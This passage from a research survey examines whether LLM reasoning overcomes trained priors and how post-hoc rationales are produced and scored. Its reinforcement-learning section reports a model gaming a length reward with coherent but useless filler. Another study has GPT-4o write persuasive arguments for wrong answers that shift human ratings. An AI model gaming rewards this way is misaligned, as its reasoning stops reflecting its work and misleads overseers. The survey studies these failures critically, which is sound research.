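Reasoning added little to accuracy. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL scored about the same as the ordinary version. Thinking improved the small Gemma-4 model but did not consistently improve the 31-billion-parameter one. These comparisons use overall accuracy, so a loss on ordinary pictures could hide a gain on altered ones. The researchers also limited thinking runs to 1,024 tokens, which may be too short for a model that normally reasons at length.

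### Reasoning about questions that divide people

On subjective tasks, the best prediction may be that people will disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models to predict what share of annotators would give a text a certain label. They measured the error as the average gap between the real share p and the predicted share p̂ over all the texts in a dataset D:

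Error = (1 / |D|) × Σ |p − p̂|

If two of five annotators call a post hateful, p is 0.4. A model that predicts 0.1 has an error of 0.3 on that post.

The researchers compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series with ordinary models built on the same base models. They used five datasets covering hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot responses. On texts that divided annotators, the reasoning models did better in only 18% of matched comparisons, but asking the ordinary models to reason step by step usually helped them. For positive emotions, with no demonstrations in the prompt, the average error was 0.294 when ordinary models answered directly, 0.237 when they reasoned step by step, and 0.260 for reasoning models. Without demonstrations, the reasoning models also beat direct answers on three of the other four datasets, so writing a trace does not seem to fully explain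 their weaker results.

Ni and colleagues suspect that the cause is training, because developers train reasoning models on math and code, where each problem has one right answer. They read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart disagreed. In 85% of them, R1's response focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed that people would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model's response took annotators' different backgrounds into account. Forcing reasoning models to reason for longer rarely helped.

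Five demonstrations did not help overall either, and on the divisive texts they increased the error more often than they reduced it. A small model trained on thousands of human judgments beat the best language model on four of the five sets of divisive texts. The disagreements therefore follow patterns that a short prompt did not convey.

Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, studied four yes-or-no tasks at Netflix, such as judging whether a user's query is sensitive or whether a suggested title answers a request. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". An unnamed proprietary general-purpose model scored 0.901 on query sensitivity when it answered directly and 0.887 when it had to reason first. On suggested titles, reasoning raised its score from 0.513 to 0.520. Scores typically varied between runs by less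 than 0.01, so the loss is small and the gain may be chance. Reasoning made a larger difference when the researchers took a majority vote over eight attempts at judging whether responses were sensitive, lowering the score from 0.690 to 0.574.

Reasoning helped Mistral-7B on all four tasks and Qwen2.5-7B on two. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen's heavier training on math, which they think taught it a style of reasoning that doesn't suit human judgments. Two models that differ in many other ways are too few to establish this.

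A drop in accuracy when a model reasons does not by itself show that a prior is at work. Suppose a user asks for "something to cry to", and annotators consider the request harmless. A model that answers directly might also call it harmless, because its training inclines it to label most film requests that way. If it reasons first, it might bring up the user's mental health and call the request sensitive. The reasoning would then have made the answer worse by moving it away from the prior. To show that a prior was responsible, researchers would have to estimate it and check whether the mistaken answers moved towards it. The Netflix study did not do this.

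Dong and colleagues did find that the model's answers could change a great deal. When they told the proprietary model to reason as each of 1,500 personas, its scores on one of the sensitivity tasks ranged from 0.416 to 0.792. The best of 1,500 scores will be partly due to luck, but a range this wide suggests that the model had no single fixed way of judging the requests. However, adopting a persona may just replace one prior with another, without making the model rely more on the request.

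### How training can produce useless reasoning

The Netflix researchers then tried to improve the two small models by reinforcement learning. Each model wrote eight responses per item. A response earned 1 for the right label and 0 for the wrong one, regardless of the quality of its reasoning. Training made the higher-scoring responses more likely.

After about 70 training steps, Qwen's responses became much shorter and its accuracy on most tasks fell. Dong and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse". They think that guessing the label soon earned as much reward as reasoning about it, so training favored the guesses. They tried three ways of adding length to the reward, with these results for query sensitivity:

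| What the reward covered | Typical length in tokens | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 300 | 0.805 |
| Right label only | 170 | 0.749 |
| Right label, plus an unlimited bonus for length | 8,192 | 0.210 |
| Right label, minus a penalty for short responses | 990 | 0.760 |
| Right label, plus a capped length bonus for correct responses only | 980 | 0.851 |

The unlimited bonus led the model to write repetitive nonsense until it reached the maximum length. For the penalty, the researchers set a target of 1,000 tokens and used the formula

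Reward = label reward + 0.0002 × min(0, length − 1,000)

Under this formula, a 170-token response loses 0.166 whether its label is right or wrong, and a 1,000-token response loses nothing. A model can therefore earn more by adding 830 tokens of any text. Qwen learned to write what the researchers describe as "coherent but functionally useless filler text" before it guessed. They did not have people rate the filler's coherence or test whether removing it changed the answers. Still, the longer responses scored only 0.011 higher than the collapsed ones, so the extra text probably contributed little. Rewarding length in training can evidently produce readable reasoning that has little to do with the answer.

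The best reward gave the bonus only when the label was right. Accuracy rose well above the starting point, which suggests the model made better use of its reasoning. But a correct response earned the bonus even if the long trace did not influence the label, so the higher accuracy is not evidence that the rationales were faithful.

### Beliefs before and after reasoning

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, measured how much reasoning changes a model's belief. The study used 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power is renewable, with about nine passages of conflicting evidence for each. The models read the passages, gave an initial response, and then received the instruction "Now reason step by step about the evidence". On average, the reasoning changed the probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. Naphade concludes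 that the reasoning mainly rationalized beliefs the models already held.

However, those beliefs were not simply priors, because the models had already read the evidence. Naphade's appendix calls the initial belief "context-driven", so the models may have been defending a conclusion they drew from the passages. They had also given a response before they reasoned, and may have been sticking to it. The result doesn't show what would have happened if they had reasoned first.

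Another of Naphade's experiments shows that text in a prompt can overcome a prior on contested questions. Naphade gave four models up to ten passages that all opposed their initial answers. The models changed their answers on 63% to 68% of questions when the passages came from different documents, and on 70% to 77% when they were paraphrases of a single document. The models were not weighing the evidence well, because paraphrases of one argument are weaker evidence than the same number of separate arguments.

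### Whether checkable answers explain the difference

Most successful attempts to override a prior used questions whose answers anyone could check, such as the number of legs in a picture. The disappointing results with reasoning came mostly from questions of judgment. One explanation is that reasoning models learn from checkable problems and then treat other tasks as if they also had one right answer. Ni and colleagues found some evidence for this when they asked models for the most likely label and sampled ten answers, instead of asking what share of annotators would choose it. With this method, reasoning models predicted the majority label better than ordinary models in 62.5% of comparisons.

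But this division has exceptions. Ordinary models often got worse at math as Chung and colleagues added worked solutions, even though math answers are easy to check. Thinking didn't consistently help with the pictures, which are equally easy to check. Among the subjective tasks, reasoning helped Mistral on every Netflix task and usually helped ordinary models predict disagreement.

Besides differing in whether their answers are checkable, the studies used different numbers of demonstrations, up to 128 in the math prompts and at most five in the prompts about disagreement. It may matter more whether the demonstrations follow a consistent rule. Sixteen examples can convey the rule "count the legs in the picture," but emotion labels that combine different annotators' votes may not follow such a simple rule. A model that finds no clear pattern in its prompt has to rely mostly on its training.

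A more direct test would use emotion labels from one consistent annotator. Researchers could give a reasoning model 5, 40 and 128 examples of that person's labels, estimate its task prior with scrambled versions of the same prompts, and measure the prior's pull with thinking on and off. If the pull fell as examples were added, even though the task remained subjective, the earlier shortage of consistent examples would be a better explanation than the lack of checkable answers. If it fell only with thinking on, the reasoning would have helped the model use the examples.

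## Rationales written to order for a given answer

When a model chooses its own answer, researchers have to infer from indirect signs whether it did so before writing the rationale. They can remove that doubt by choosing the answer themselves and asking the model only for the reasons. Every rationale is then post hoc, and they can study how convincing it is and how closely its wording depends on the answer.

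### Reasoning towards a known answer

An early use of this method was to produce training data. In 2022 few datasets contained step-by-step reasoning, because people had to write it by hand. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had the small open model GPT-J write its own reasoning. They showed it a few questions with rationales, asked it to answer thousands more in the same style, and kept the rationales that ended in the right answer. They trained the original model on these, used the improved version to write a new batch, and repeated the cycle.

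The cycle eventually stalls because the model learns nothing from questions it gets wrong. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues added a step called rationalisation, in which they marked the right answer in the prompt and asked for a rationale again. In one of their examples, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, the answer marked as correct is "grocery cart", and the rationale is that a cart makes the most sense for holding groceries. If the new rationale led to the right answer, the researchers added it to the training data without the hint, as if the model had found the answer unaided.

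A model writes an ordinary reasoning trace R from the question Q alone, P(R | Q), and a rationalised trace from the question and the answer A, P(R | Q, A). Adding rationalised traces to the training data raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, from 68.8% to 72.5%. A GPT-J trained on the answers alone scored 60.0%. On grade-school math, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, but there rationalisation supplied just 0.5% of the training problems. Post-hoc rationales can evidently be useful training data, even though the model that wrote them had failed to find the answers by itself.

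The filter checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning can pass. Zelikman and colleagues collected faulty rationales that ended in correct answers. One question asks where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run home, and the model wrote, "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree." Another asks where Billy waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people wait for flights at an airport but concluded "train station", which is the correct answer in the dataset.

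The train station example came from runs in which the model also saw some hints during training. Zelikman and colleagues think it had learned that the final answer always matches the hint. The result was incoherent because the reasoning led to the airport while the hint supplied the train station. A model given the answer in advance may still write reasoning that doesn't lead to it.

### Arguing for and against the same answer

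Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested whether rationales written to order can change people's minds. They took 50 questions from CommonsenseQA and 50 from Social IQa, which covers social situations. They paired each question with its right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, for 200 question-answer pairs. GPT-4o wrote one argument for each answer and one against it, each at most two sentences long. The researchers told it to take the assigned side "no matter what" and to be as creative as needed. They had chosen GPT-4o after four people compared arguments from four models and picked its arguments most often, though these people found the models' arguments quite similar.

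One question is where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer is "bedroom". GPT-4o argued for this answer by writing that a bedroom is a private space where someone can listen undisturbed, and against it by writing that people in many households share the bedroom, so privacy is hard to ensure. Neither argument adds evidence about the person in the question. The opposing argument works by raising a circumstance that would make the answer wrong if it were true.

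People recruited online in the United States rated how plausible each answer was on a scale from 1 to 5: impossible, technically possible, plausible, likely and very likely. Some saw the supporting argument, some the opposing one, and some both. Each pair received five ratings in each condition, for a total of 3,000 new ratings. For ratings without an argument, Palta and colleagues used 1,000 judgments from their 2024 study. The table gives the mean rating without an argument and the change with each kind of argument.

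| Dataset | Answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa | Right | 4.1 | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| Social IQa | Wrong | 2.3 | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| CommonsenseQA | Right | 4.4 | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 |
| CommonsenseQA | Wrong | 2.4 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 |

Arguments for wrong answers made them seem more plausible, and arguments against right answers lowered their ratings by more than a full point. Right answers started with higher ratings and so had more room to drop, which probably explains part of the difference between them and wrong answers. An argument's length had almost no relation to its effect.

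Palta and colleagues used chi-squared tests to compare the distribution of ratings with and without each kind of argument. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the argument had no effect. For opposing arguments, it was about 0.000000002 on Social IQa and 0.0000009 on CommonsenseQA. For both arguments together, it was 0.001 on Social IQa and 0.0006 on CommonsenseQA. For supporting arguments, it was 0.001 on CommonsenseQA but 0.069 on Social IQa, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They report no separate tests for right and wrong answers, whose ratings moved in opposite directions when people saw a supporting argument, so the tests don't show whether the rise of 0.47 or the fall of 0.26 is statistically significant on its own.

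Surprisingly, an argument for a right answer lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the philosopher Paul Grice's view that people in conversation expect each other to say as much as necessary and no more. If someone bothers to argue that an obvious answer is plausible, a listener may infer that it is at most plausible. The rating scale makes this inference easy, because its middle point is labeled "plausible" and the right answers had started above 4. In one example, a teacher plays the piano while explaining a song to students, and GPT-4o argued that "music room" is a plausible setting because schools usually keep pianos there. The mean rating fell by one point. The researchers did not test this explanation, which they could do by having the model argue that the answer is "very likely".

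The fall could also be partly due to using older ratings as the baseline. If the new raters were more reluctant to use the ends of the scale, right answers would drop and wrong answers would rise, which is the pattern in the "argument for" column. A fairer measure of persuasion compares the new groups with each other, since this doesn't depend on the earlier raters. Wrong answers on Social IQa averaged 2.81 with a supporting argument and 1.85 with an opposing one, and on CommonsenseQA the averages were 2.86 and 1.96. Whether GPT-4o argued for or against a wrong answer thus changed its average rating by about one point out of five.

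In a regression, Palta and colleagues also found that answers with higher initial ratings gained less or lost more. Some of this would happen even if the argument had no effect, because the change is the new rating minus the old one. If five raters happened to be generous the first time, the next five will tend to give a lower score.

Language models were easier to persuade than people. The researchers gave 17 models the same material, told them to take the arguments into account, and collected 13,600 ratings. Supporting arguments raised the models' average ratings of wrong answers by 0.82 to 1.03 points, depending on the dataset and the group of models. They also raised the models' ratings of right answers by 0.25 to 0.42 points, whereas people's ratings of right answers had fallen. Opposing arguments lowered the models' ratings of right answers by 1.09 to 1.74 points. All tests on the models'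 ratings gave p-values below 0.0001.

Because a model may favor text like its own, Palta and colleagues reported results for OpenAI's eight models separately from those for the nine others. The OpenAI models reacted more strongly to opposing arguments, as expected if they favored GPT-4o's writing. But the two groups reacted about equally to supporting arguments, so such favoritism can't be a complete explanation.

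People and models sometimes disagreed sharply about the same argument. In one question, Quinn has moved to a new house, and a wrong answer is that he will next want to "reload his things". GPT-4o's rationale was that reloading might mean unpacking and rearranging his belongings. People's mean rating fell by 1.2 points, while the average rating from each group of models rose by 1. A model that judges answers may therefore accept a strained reading that people reject.

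The raters judged only the answers, so their ratings don't measure the coherence of the arguments. In at least one case, GPT-4o was asked to argue against "library" as a place to find many clothing stores but wrote about a mall instead, and conceded that malls commonly have them. The mean human rating of "library" rose by 0.6.

### Three measures of dependence on the answer

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied rationales written as training data. Developers often have good answers without the reasoning behind them, so they give a model the question and the answer and have it write a reasoning trace that connects the two. They then train a second model, the student, on these traces. The student has to reason without seeing the answer, so a trace that relies heavily on the answer may teach it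 habits it can't use. Peng and colleagues call the answer's influence on the trace "anchoring" and measure it in three ways.

Suppose a user asks for a quiet town in Portugal, and the given answer is "Évora has Roman ruins and cork forests."

Lexical anchoring measures how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the trace:

Lexical = Σ idf(w) × min(count of w in R, count of w in A) / Σ idf(w) × count of w in A

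Both sums cover the content words w that appear in the answer but not in the question. The weight idf(w) is larger for words that are rare across all the answers. The answer about Évora has five content words that are not in the question: "Évora", "Roman", "ruins", "cork" and "forests". If they had equal weights and the trace contained only "Roman" and "ruins", the score would be 2/5, or 0.4.

A trace can avoid all five words and still follow the answer closely, for example by explaining that an inland town with ancient remains would suit someone who wants quiet. Trajectory anchoring is meant to detect this. It measures how much easier each token of the trace is to predict when the answer is visible:

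Trajectory = (1/T) × Σ [H(next token | Q, R so far) − H(next token | Q, A, R so far)]

T is the number of tokens in the trace, and H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's prediction. Suppose the trace has reached "an inland town with". Without the answer, the model assigns equal probability to four next words, so the entropy is 2 bits. With the answer, it assigns equal probability to only two, so the entropy is 1 bit and this position contributes a gap of 1 bit. To save computation, Peng and colleagues measured the gap at five points in each trace instead of at every token.

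Probabilistic anchoring works in the other direction and measures how much the finished trace helps to predict the answer:

Probabilistic = [ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / −ℓ(A | Q)

Here ℓ is the average base-2 logarithm of the probability of each token in the answer, so −ℓ is the answer's average surprisal in bits per token. Suppose the surprisal is 2 bits per token without the trace, which corresponds to a typical probability of 25% for each token. With the trace it is 0.5 bits, or a probability of about 71%. The score is (−0.5 + 2) / 2 = 0.75, meaning that the trace has removed three-quarters of the uncertainty about the answer. If a trace makes the answer harder to predict, the score is set to 0.

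Sound reasoning should also make its conclusion easier to predict, so a high probabilistic score is not always a fault. Some measures of a rationale's quality give higher scores for this. The actual scores in this study were far below 0.75. The answers were whole chatbot responses, whose wording can seldom be predicted from a short trace, and traces written with the answer visible removed only about 6% of the uncertainty about the response on average.

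### Telling the model to hide the answer

Peng and colleagues took questions that people had put to chatbots on LMArena, a site where users compare models, and had a large model, Qwen3-Max, write polished answers. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, then wrote reasoning traces for these questions after seeing the answers. One prompt asked for an explanation. Another also told the model three times not to reveal or hint at the answer. A stronger version added that the model would be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler" if it leaked the answer. The final row in the table is for a method that has the model write an outline first. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 0 is the level of traces written without seeing the answer, so the scores are not percentages.

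| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the answer, with threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling a model to hide the answer slightly reduced word overlap but increased trajectory anchoring by about 11%. Peng and colleagues compare this with the psychological finding that people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more. To avoid revealing an answer, a writer has to keep checking whether the next words would reveal it, so the answer still influences every word choice. In the Portugal example, a model avoiding "Évora" and "Roman ruins" would have to take both into account when choosing its descriptions.

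This explanation is still a hypothesis. Peng and colleagues predict that a model told to hide the answer will direct more attention to it and represent it more clearly in its internal activations, but they have not tested either prediction. The trajectory gap could also widen simply because vague phrases such as "a town with older remains" are much harder to predict for a reader who doesn't know what they refer to than for one who does.

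The effect may also be small. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, instructions to hide the answer raised trajectory anchoring only from 49.6 to 50.8, or to 50.4 when they included the threat. An earlier version of the study used a different measure, based on how entropy rises and falls within a trace. After the researchers recalibrated it, the ordinary instruction to hide the answer no longer increased the score, and they dropped the measure. The results support a more modest conclusion, that keeping the answer's words out of a trace does little to make the trace independent of the answer.

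### Writing an outline first

Peng and colleagues propose a two-stage alternative. The model first writes a numbered outline, which they call a skeleton. Each step has one of eight labels, such as planning, inference, evaluation or backtracking, and a short description of what to do. The description must leave out the result, so the model can write "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The model then follows the outline to write the full trace. It can see the answer throughout, but the outline gives it something else to follow.

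All three kinds of anchoring fell. The share of traces with low scores on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring rose from 38.0% to 54.8%. Of the traces, 98.9% still pointed to the same kind of response as the given answer, compared with 99.6% for the simple prompt, so the drop in anchoring did not come from traces going off topic.

The researchers then trained student models on 100,000 traces from each method, written by a much larger model. In an improved version of the outline method, they first trained that larger model to write good outlines and traces. These are the results for Qwen3-8B as the student:

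| Training traces | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | not reported | not reported | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Explain the answer | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Hide the answer, with threat | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Outline first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Outline first, trained writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

The outline methods did best on ArenaHard, which consists of difficult requests from real users, and on MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps to instructions over a long conversation. Every version of Qwen3-8B scored lower after training than before on both GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a math competition for high-school students. A larger student, Qwen3-32B, slightly exceeded its original science score with the improved outline method (65.2 compared with 64.1),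 but its math score fell whichever traces it learned from.

Peng and colleagues attribute the losses in math partly to a lack of competition problems in the training data and partly to traces that teach a confident, linear style of reasoning, which fails when the answer isn't known in advance. They did not test students trained on traces written without the answer on AIME, so it isn't clear how much of the damage came from seeing the answer. They did make that comparison on ArenaHard, with 16,000 examples. Students scored 45.2 with ordinary reasoning traces, 44.0 with answer-visible traces, and 48.2 with outline traces, so seeing the answer by itself lowered the score by only 1.2 points.

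Two language models also graded 500 traces from each method. They first saw only the question and the trace, and rated whether the reasoning could stand on its own. For traces from the simple prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average of 4.4 out of 5 and GPT-5.4 gave 3.6. The judges then saw the answer too and rated how far it seemed to drive the trace, giving averages of 3.6 and 4.5 respectively. A trace can therefore look fairly self-contained and still seem strongly answer-driven to a judge who can see the answer. Some traces contained direct signs that the answer had been supplied, such as a claim that the thought process "aligns perfectly" with the response provided.

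The outline reduces the answer's influence but doesn't remove it. Peng and colleagues kept the question the same, replaced the visible answer with a different one, and had the model write a new trace. The simple prompt scored 0.903 and the outline method 0.856, where a higher score means more of the content words changed. They give no score for two traces written for the same answer, so it's unclear how much of this change is ordinary variation.

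### Supplied answers and the model's own

GPT-4o could argue both that a bedroom is private and that it isn't, so a convincing rationale from it is weak evidence that the answer is right. But arguing for an answer on request shows only that a model can write such a rationale, not that it starts from an answer when someone simply asks it a question. For example, a model might write coherent defences of both "joy" and "annoyance" as labels for "Great, another Monday". Those defences wouldn't show whether the model, when labeling the comment without such instructions, chose "joy" before writing its rationale.

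Writing a rationale for a supplied answer may also be harder than writing one for an answer the model already prefers. Zelikman and colleagues used hints only for questions the model had got wrong, and half of the answers that GPT-4o had to defend were wrong. A prior-driven answer fits what the model learned in training, so the model may produce reasons for it more easily. None of these studies compared the two cases.

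The anchoring measures don't close this gap. Peng and colleagues treat traces written from the question alone as authentic reasoning, and these had very low trajectory scores. But the measures cover only the influence of an answer written by another model. If Qwen3-4B had internally settled on its own answer, that answer could have influenced its predictions equally whether or not the other model's answer was in the prompt. Its influence would then cancel out in the subtraction, and the trace would still score low.

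## How the quality of a rationale is scored

The anchoring measures work only when someone other than the model supplies the answer. To grade rationales for a model's own answers, researchers ask people to rate them, measure how much they help an observer predict the answer, or use another program to check the steps. The rationale that takes "great" in "Great, another Monday" as approval and concludes "joy" could score well on most of these methods. This is because they measure how well a rationale supports an answer, and a model can support an answer well regardless of how it reached that answer.

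### Ratings by people

Raters usually see the question, the model's answer and its rationale, and judge whether the rationale justifies the answer. In *ZARA*, Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023) let raters reply "no", "weak no", "weak yes" or "yes", scored these replies from 1 to 4, and counted a rationale as plausible if its average was above 2.5. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) first asked raters whether the rationale justified the answer, yes or no, and scored it −1 if it did not. For the remaining rationales, raters chose how much additional information each supplied, from none (0) to enough (3).

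Raters often disagree on such questions. Chen, Yen and colleagues had three graduate students judge 100 of the same examples and measured their agreement with Randolph's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here k is the number of possible replies, and 1/k is the agreement expected if raters picked replies at random. Kappa was 0.60 for rationales about which of two sentences makes no sense, 0.56 for whether a post is offensive, 0.49 for common-sense questions, and 0.36 for whether one sentence follows from another. If k is 4, a kappa of 0.36 means two raters gave the same reply only about 52% of the time.

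Chen, Yen and colleagues also compared the ratings with the correctness of the answers, using 350 examples from each of the four tasks. Answers were much more likely to be correct when raters found the rationale plausible, but some wrong answers also had plausible rationales. For example, one question describes a man on an object made for people to relax in. The correct answer is "bed", but the model answered "couch" and explained that a couch is an object made for humans to relax in. Chen, Yen and colleagues point out that some earlier studies had people rate only the rationales for correct answers, which may overestimate the quality of a model's explanations.

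A plausible rationale is a good sign of a correct answer only where the model's prior is usually right. Suppose a model reads 90 sincere comments and 10 sarcastic ones, takes them all literally, and writes a plausible rationale for each. If it labels all the sincere comments correctly, 90% of its rationales accompany correct answers, but none of the rationales for the sarcastic comments do.

Raters who notice the sarcasm would probably reject the "joy" rationale, unless they judge only whether the label follows from the reasoning. Experts in the scrambling study used that as one of their two criteria.

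### Predicting the model's answer

Simulatability is how well a rationale lets an observer predict the model's answer. The observer can be a person or another model, and must predict the answer the model gave, even if it is wrong. Researchers compare the observer's accuracy with and without the rationale, because some answers are easy to guess from the question alone.

A rationale can also help an observer predict the answer by simply stating it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, and they count a rationale as leaking if the observer can predict the answer from it without seeing the question. By this test, about 85% of human explanations leaked the answer in a set of common-sense questions, and about 97% in a set of inference problems. Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself, but they want to know whether the rest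 of the explanation helps.

For each example, they subtract the observer's result without the rationale from the result with it, counting a correct prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0. They then average these differences separately for leaking and non-leaking rationales:

LAS = ½ × (average difference when leaking + average difference when not leaking)

Suppose 90 of 100 rationales leak and raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 100%, while the other 10 lower it from 60% to 50%. The overall gain is 26 percentage points, but the LAS is only (30 − 10) / 2, or 10 points, because it gives the 10 non-leaking rationales as much total weight as the 90 leaking ones. LAS can't be computed if every rationale leaks, since there are then no non-leaking examples to average.

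Hase and colleagues used T5, a small language model, as the observer. To check this choice, three of them acted as observers for 600 examples. Their judgments of leakage correlated fairly well with T5's (0.53, where 1 is perfect), but their scores for individual rationales correlated only weakly with T5's (0.29). A rationale's score therefore depends a good deal on who the observer is.

For the Monday comment, the score depends on the observer, even though the rationale and the process behind the answer stay the same. A person who hears the sarcasm would first predict the label "annoyance", then read the rationale and correctly change the prediction to "joy", for a score of 1. An observer model that also tends to read "great" literally would predict "joy" from the start, for a score of 0.

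In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) use a variant in which the observer predicts the correct label instead of the model's answer. The "joy" rationale would score low on this measure if it led an observer away from the correct label, "annoyance". But that score would reflect the model's wrong answer, and a rationale that faithfully explained the same mistake would also score low.

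Hase and colleagues also collected 902 crowdsourced ratings of explanations on a five-point scale. These ratings did not correlate well with LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. Leaking explanations averaged 2.58 on the common-sense questions and 3.21 on the inference problems, compared with 2.44 and 3.02 for the others. The differences are small, but they suggest that raters partly reward a rationale for stating its conclusion clearly.

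### Measuring new information

*REV* takes a different approach to rationales that only restate the answer. For each question x and answer y, Chen, Brahman and colleagues first construct a vacuous rationale, b, which combines the two in a sentence. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", b is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then measure how much the real rationale, r, adds to b:

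REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

Here g and g′ are trained models that estimate the probability of the answer, one from r and b, and the other from b alone. A positive score means the rationale adds information supporting the answer. A score of 0 means it adds nothing, and a negative score means it makes the answer less likely.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, found that a rationale can score well on REV by stating the answer more plainly than b does. They try to make the evaluating model ignore such statements. Their method has three stages:

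1. They train a small model to predict the label from the rationale alone and identify the words it relies on most. A small model is unlikely to learn complex reasoning, so these words will mostly be ones that give the answer away.
2. They have another model rewrite those parts of each rationale to suit each possible label, while keeping the correct label attached. Copies of one rationale might then end in "joy", "anger" and "sadness" but all carry the label "joy".
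3. They train the evaluating model on all the copies, with a penalty that discourages it from relying on anything that varies between them.

The final score compares this model with one that sees only the question:

RORA = average of [log p(y | x, r) − log p₀(y | x)]

Two possible rationales for labeling the Monday comment "joy" are "The answer is joy" and "The writer opens with 'great', a word of approval." Suppose one model assigns "joy" a probability of 0.80 given the vacuous sentence "The writer greets another Monday with joy", and another assigns it 0.60 given only the comment. These and the other probabilities in this table are invented, and the scores use natural logarithms.

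| Rationale | Probability of "joy" for REV | REV | Probability of "joy" for RORA | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is joy." | 0.99 | ln(0.99 / 0.80) = 0.21 | 0.60 | ln(0.60 / 0.60) = 0 |
| "The writer opens with 'great', a word of approval." | 0.88 | ln(0.88 / 0.80) = 0.10 | 0.75 | ln(0.75 / 0.60) = 0.22 |

REV gives a higher score to the rationale that only states the answer, because that rationale removes any uncertainty about the answer that remained after the vacuous sentence. The model that RORA uses has been trained to ignore the word "joy", so the same rationale does not improve its predictions.

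Jiang and colleagues saw the same reversal on true-or-false questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written rationale lists relevant facts, for example that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride them. The two columns use different scales, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Rationale | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | −0.038 | 0.115 |
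| Relevant facts, then the answer | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer combined in a sentence | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Adding the answer to the facts hardly changed the RORA score, as Jiang and colleagues intended. RORA also ranked rationales from four language models in the same order as human raters, with GPT-4 first. This agreement is weaker evidence for the method, because a simplified version without the three-stage correction produced the same order.

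Neither score shows whether prior beliefs drove an answer. Chen, Brahman and colleagues applied REV to reasoning traces from GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA on common-sense questions. GPT-3 answered 77% correctly and LaMDA 59%, but their average REV scores were similar, at 0.92 and 0.99. Within each model, rationales for right and wrong answers also had similar score distributions, and most scores were positive. The researchers acknowledge that REV doesn't check facts and can reward a rationale for a wrong answer. The false claim that the writer approves of Monday could therefore raise the score.

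RORA would probably also reward that claim if the researcher used it to evaluate the label "joy". Emotion labels are also difficult for RORA because a small model would learn that "happy" predicts "joy". RORA might then discount a sentence about the writer's happiness as leakage, even though the sentence is a proper step in the reasoning.

### Whether the label and rationale depend on the same input

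A rationale might support an answer and still come from a computation unrelated to the one that produced the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues designed two tests for this and ran them on T5 models trained to give a label followed by a rationale. The tests require access to the model's internals.

Wiegreffe and colleagues test what they call robustness equivalence by adding random noise to the numerical representation of the question. If the answer and the rationale are connected, both should remain stable under mild noise and break down at about the same noise level. On common-sense questions, both held up while the variance of the noise was 15 or less and deteriorated at 20. For a question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model kept answering "have fun" with a sensible rationale up to 15, but at 20 neither the answer nor the rationale was valid.

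The other test, feature importance agreement, identifies the words in the input that most affect the label. The researchers mask 10%, 20% or 30% of the words, starting with the most important, retrain the model on the masked text, and measure the quality of its rationales. They also do the reverse, masking the words that most affect the rationale and measuring the accuracy of the labels. Masking important words lowered both rationale quality and label accuracy more than masking random words did, so the label and the rationale relied on some of the same input.

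Wiegreffe and colleagues consider this association necessary for faithfulness, because a large model could learn to predict labels and imitate human explanations as separate skills. The association isn't sufficient, and neither is the consistency that Parcalabescu and Frank describe.

Masking "great" in the Monday comment might remove both the label "joy" and the sentence about approval, but all three routes from a prior to an answer could produce that result. The tests could still expose one kind of unfaithful rationale. If the model labels nearly every short comment "joy", masking "great" would change the rationale but not the label.

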